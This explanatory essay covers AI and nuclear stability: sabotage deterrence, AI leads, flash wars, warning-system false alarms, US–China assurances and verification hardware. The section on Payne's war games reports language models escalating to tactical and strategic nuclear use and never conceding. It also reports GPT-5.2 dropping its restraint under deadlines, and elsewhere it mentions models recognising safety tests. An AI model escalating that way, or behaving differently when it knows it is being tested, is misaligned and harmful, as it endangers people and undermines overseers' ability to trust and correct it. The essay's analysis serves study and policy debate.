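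Spreading the computing over many sites would make sabotage less effective. If an attacker disables five of a training run's 20 equal data centres, a 100-day run would take about 133 days, ignoring any delay in restarting it. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that leading projects still rely on very large data centres, and that a state could threaten other targets. Adding other targets would strengthen the threat but bring back the risk of the wider war that sabotage was supposed to avoid.

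Sabotage is also a poor deterrent if the target doesn't recognize it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend attacks that look like ordinary computer faults because they are less likely to cause a diplomatic crisis, but a government that blames its own engineers for the failure has no new reason to fear its rival.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a more serious flaw. A country whose nuclear-armed submarines would survive an attack can wait until afterwards to respond, but sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds, so uncertainty encourages leaders to act early. Supporters can reply that if every state expects sabotage, none will begin a dangerous project and nobody will have to carry out the threat. The threat of sabotage could discourage an open race for superintelligence, but it seems much less stable than nuclear deterrence.

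### How long a lead would last

The temptation to attack depends partly on how long leaders expect a rival's advantage to last. An AI model, unlike a fleet of submarines, can be copied, and Brundage notes that RAND found leading AI companies were years away from reliably protecting their models against capable foreign intelligence services. He expects other countries to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by how much computing power they have to adapt and run models. A country that stole a model could use it within days but might be able to run far fewer copies than the country it stole from.

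China seems able to catch up quickly in at least some respects. Chow reported that within months its models nearly matched American ones at recognising safety tests. But a government that compared only public models could misjudge who was ahead, because Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses with models they had not released.

A short lead may also be worth more than it sounds. If AI made research ten times as fast, six months would bring five years of progress at the normal pace. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that an early lead might also grow, because better AI helps build the next generation.

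Turning research into military power still takes time. If a country designs a new missile interceptor six months before its rival but needs five years to build enough of them, the rival has four and a half years to respond after catching up on the design. Software has no such delay, so a lead in hacking could matter sooner than a lead in missile defence. Overall, leads in ordinary AI seem too brief and too hard to exploit to allow a disarming attack. This conclusion would be weaker if AI progress became fast and self-reinforcing.

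### Nuclear crises played by language models

AI could also influence a crisis through the advice it gives. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

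On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

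The table shows how often each model went at least as far as each step. Tactical use means limited nuclear strikes, for example on forces in the disputed area, and strategic attacks reach the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

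Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so GPT-5.2's 14 percent in the last column represents only two cases. In both, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. Gemini's single case was the only time in the tournament that a model deliberately chose all-out war.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its share of wins against the other models rose from zero in open-ended games to 75 percent with a deadline. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

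Payne treats a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues as a forerunner. It found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflict games. He also describes a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

These games can show that a model's restraint in one setting may disappear in another. An army that tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have expected a cautious adviser, but real crises often have deadlines. The deadline games also used different scenarios, as Payne notes, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

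These games cannot show how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear attack to a real president. The models played leaders of rival superpowers, and the instructions described one of those leaders as inclined to take risks. Every game ended with a winner, and some ended with nuclear strikes that counted as knockout victories. In a real war, the country that was struck might still retaliate from its submarines. The models may also have treated the exercise as fiction. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave better or worse.

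### How automated systems escalate together

Two systems can cause a disaster that neither side intended. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them within about 20 minutes. US regulators traced much of the fall to a program that was selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster.

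Brundage uses the crash to explain what he calls a "flash war", in which automated forces react to one another and cause great harm before people understand what is happening. Suppose two rivals each set their software to keep 10 percent more armed drones in the air than the other side. One starts with 100, and each responds within a minute. After 30 responses, one side would have more than 1,700 in the air if it owned that many. Each system would have followed its instructions correctly. If officers took a day over each response, the same build-up would take a month, giving diplomats time to stop it.

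During the 2010 flash crash, a five-second automatic pause in the futures market stopped the worst of the fall, and exchanges later cancelled some of the most extreme trades. Rival armies have no shared authority that could order a pause, and nobody can undo a missile strike. The comparison gives governments a reason to build delays into automated forces near a nuclear rival, even if each system has passed its own tests, though it doesn't show how likely a flash war is.

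### Petrov, Perimeter and launch orders

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

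Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might have recognised the error without him. His reasoning is still instructive because he considered whether the attack made sense as well as whether the signal looked real. Modern image software might recognise the reflection sooner than he did. But if it mistook the reflection for missiles, it would not check whether an enemy would plausibly start a nuclear war with only five of them, unless its designers had built it to do so.

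The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. In the best-known accounts, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, the last step was left to a small crew in a bunker, who could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. Such a system might make leaders more patient, because retaliation would not depend on their being able to order it later. But a mistaken sensor reading during a crisis could lead to a launch that no leader had chosen.

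Rendall and colleagues think automated launch could appeal to weaker nuclear states that are losing ground. The United States has shown little public sign of moving that way. According to Scharre and Depp's June 2026 reassessment, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the Pentagon gives nuclear operations lower priority in its use of AI than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. It is still bringing AI into some areas of nuclear systems, such as the cybersecurity of command networks. Scharre and Depp also credit nuclear states with modest progress towards agreeing that humans must control nuclear use.

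### What an alarm is worth

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms when real attacks are extremely rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack. Over ten million days, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks but also give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real.

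| Situation | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Alarm on an ordinary day | 9% |
| The same alarm, but false alarms are 100 times rarer | 91% |
| The same alarm in a crisis, when the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| Alarm on an ordinary day, but a second, independent sensor sees nothing | 0.1% |

The second row is the best case for AI. Software that recognised reflections, flocks of birds and routine rocket launches could make alarms far more trustworthy. The last row resembles Petrov's position and assumes a second sensor that is as accurate as the first and does not share its errors. The two might share errors if one model interpreted both sets of data.

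The crisis row shows that a false alarm is more dangerous when leaders already expect war. In the hypothetical missile warning, a model estimated a 70 percent chance of attack. If leaders accepted such an estimate without good reason, almost any alarm would look like proof to them.

Nobody could confirm by observation that a system gives only one false alarm in a million days. By the rule of three, testers would need three million alarm-free days, or more than 8,000 years. They could simulate many days instead, but the simulations would include only the reflections and faults they had thought of.

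### How AI could steady a crisis

Better warning could also give leaders more time. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to reach another continent, and staff use some of those minutes to check the warning and contact the president. If AI shortened the check from eight minutes to two, the president would have six more minutes to call the other side. That benefit would be lost if the armed forces demanded an earlier decision because the check was faster.

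*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, accepts that AI improves strategic warning but warns that it adds weaknesses and uncertainty that could lead to accidental escalation. Rendall and colleagues mention other possible benefits, including help with monitoring arms agreements and advice less distorted by emotion. Payne's results cast some doubt on the benefit of less emotional advice, since his models escalated without anger.

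The safest use of AI would be to let it dismiss a suspected attack more easily than confirm one. If it identified an apparent missile as a reflection, it could prompt staff to stand down, but people and separate sensors would still have to support any report of an attack. An enemy might try to exploit this by disguising a real attack as a false alarm. A country with a secure second strike can accept that risk more easily, because it does not have to launch before the first missiles land.

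### American and Chinese assurances

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, Britain and France, the other three nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, have made similar commitments, as have India and Pakistan, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

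In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, whereas the 2024 US–China statement covers only the decision itself. The 2024 statement would therefore allow a president to base the decision on an assessment that AI wrote from data AI selected. Russia says human judgement plays a decisive role but objects to terms such as "meaningful human control" because international law does not define them. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association, a US group that supports limits on nuclear weapons, found no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to put the principle of human control into practice. Its paper *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

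The two governments went further in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides as agreeing to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An incident channel would be especially useful if a drone or a hacking agent crossed a border by mistake, provided one side could explain the error before the other responded.

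US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described Trump and Xi's November agreement on military AI in a television interview, saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). That would presumably cover a missile attack on a fleet, but perhaps not a drone attack on one radar station that began a larger war. Bessent's description also concerns military action, so it may not cover software that interprets nuclear warnings.

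### Promises that a rival could believe

A leading country could try to reassure its rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest explain why rivals might not believe this promise. It may seem firm today if breaking it would cost the government $500 billion in lost trade, but it would mean much less if breaking it brought control of an economy many times larger. A sincere president may also have a successor with different aims. Patell and Guest think reassurance could still help, because it only needs to make rivals confident enough not to attack. Those rivals might already doubt that such power is possible, or expect to catch up.

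Hardware could make some promises easier to check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each advanced AI chip. The processor could confirm what the chip had done and enforce agreed limits on its later use, for example during the training of a powerful model. Rivals could design the processor together, or each could supply its own and have the chip lock if the two processors gave different results.

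Inspectors would also examine finished devices at random. Testing one device in 1,000 would give them a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, and about a 99 percent chance if there were 5,000. But Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. The proposal is therefore better suited to limiting large training projects than to guaranteeing that no model has been copied out. It would also require oversight of chip factories and old stocks of chips. Even then, ordinary chips could still run a small model inside a nuclear warning system.

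### What would settle the question

Navies could test whether AI can find missile submarines by hunting their own. One team would use the best AI available to search for every missile submarine at sea while the crews tried to hide. The useful measure is how often the team located all the submarines at once, since tracking most of them would not prevent retaliation. If the team never managed this over several years, Sanchez's conclusion would look sound. Governments would probably keep the results secret, but each could use its own to decide how worried to be.

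To test how AI advice affects decisions in a crisis, researchers could run a war game in which experienced officials face the same invented emergency, some with an AI adviser and some without, and vary the deadline separately from the scenario. The game should let a struck country retaliate and should not declare a winner after a nuclear exchange. If officials with AI advice escalated more often, particularly under short deadlines, that would be direct evidence that such advice is dangerous. The case for using it would be stronger if they found more peaceful options.

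Militaries could test warning software on a mix of recorded false alarms, simulated attacks, and faults invented by a separate team. Good results would support using the software to check alarms, but they could not show that its error rate is low enough to trust it with a launch decision.

The United States and China could test their new incident channel without revealing any military software. One side would report, at an unannounced time, that an imaginary drone had lost contact and crossed a border. The other would then have to find an official with the authority to pause its response. The channel might stop a local accident from spreading if this took four minutes. Neither country should let its machines respond to the other's within seconds if finding that official took four hours.
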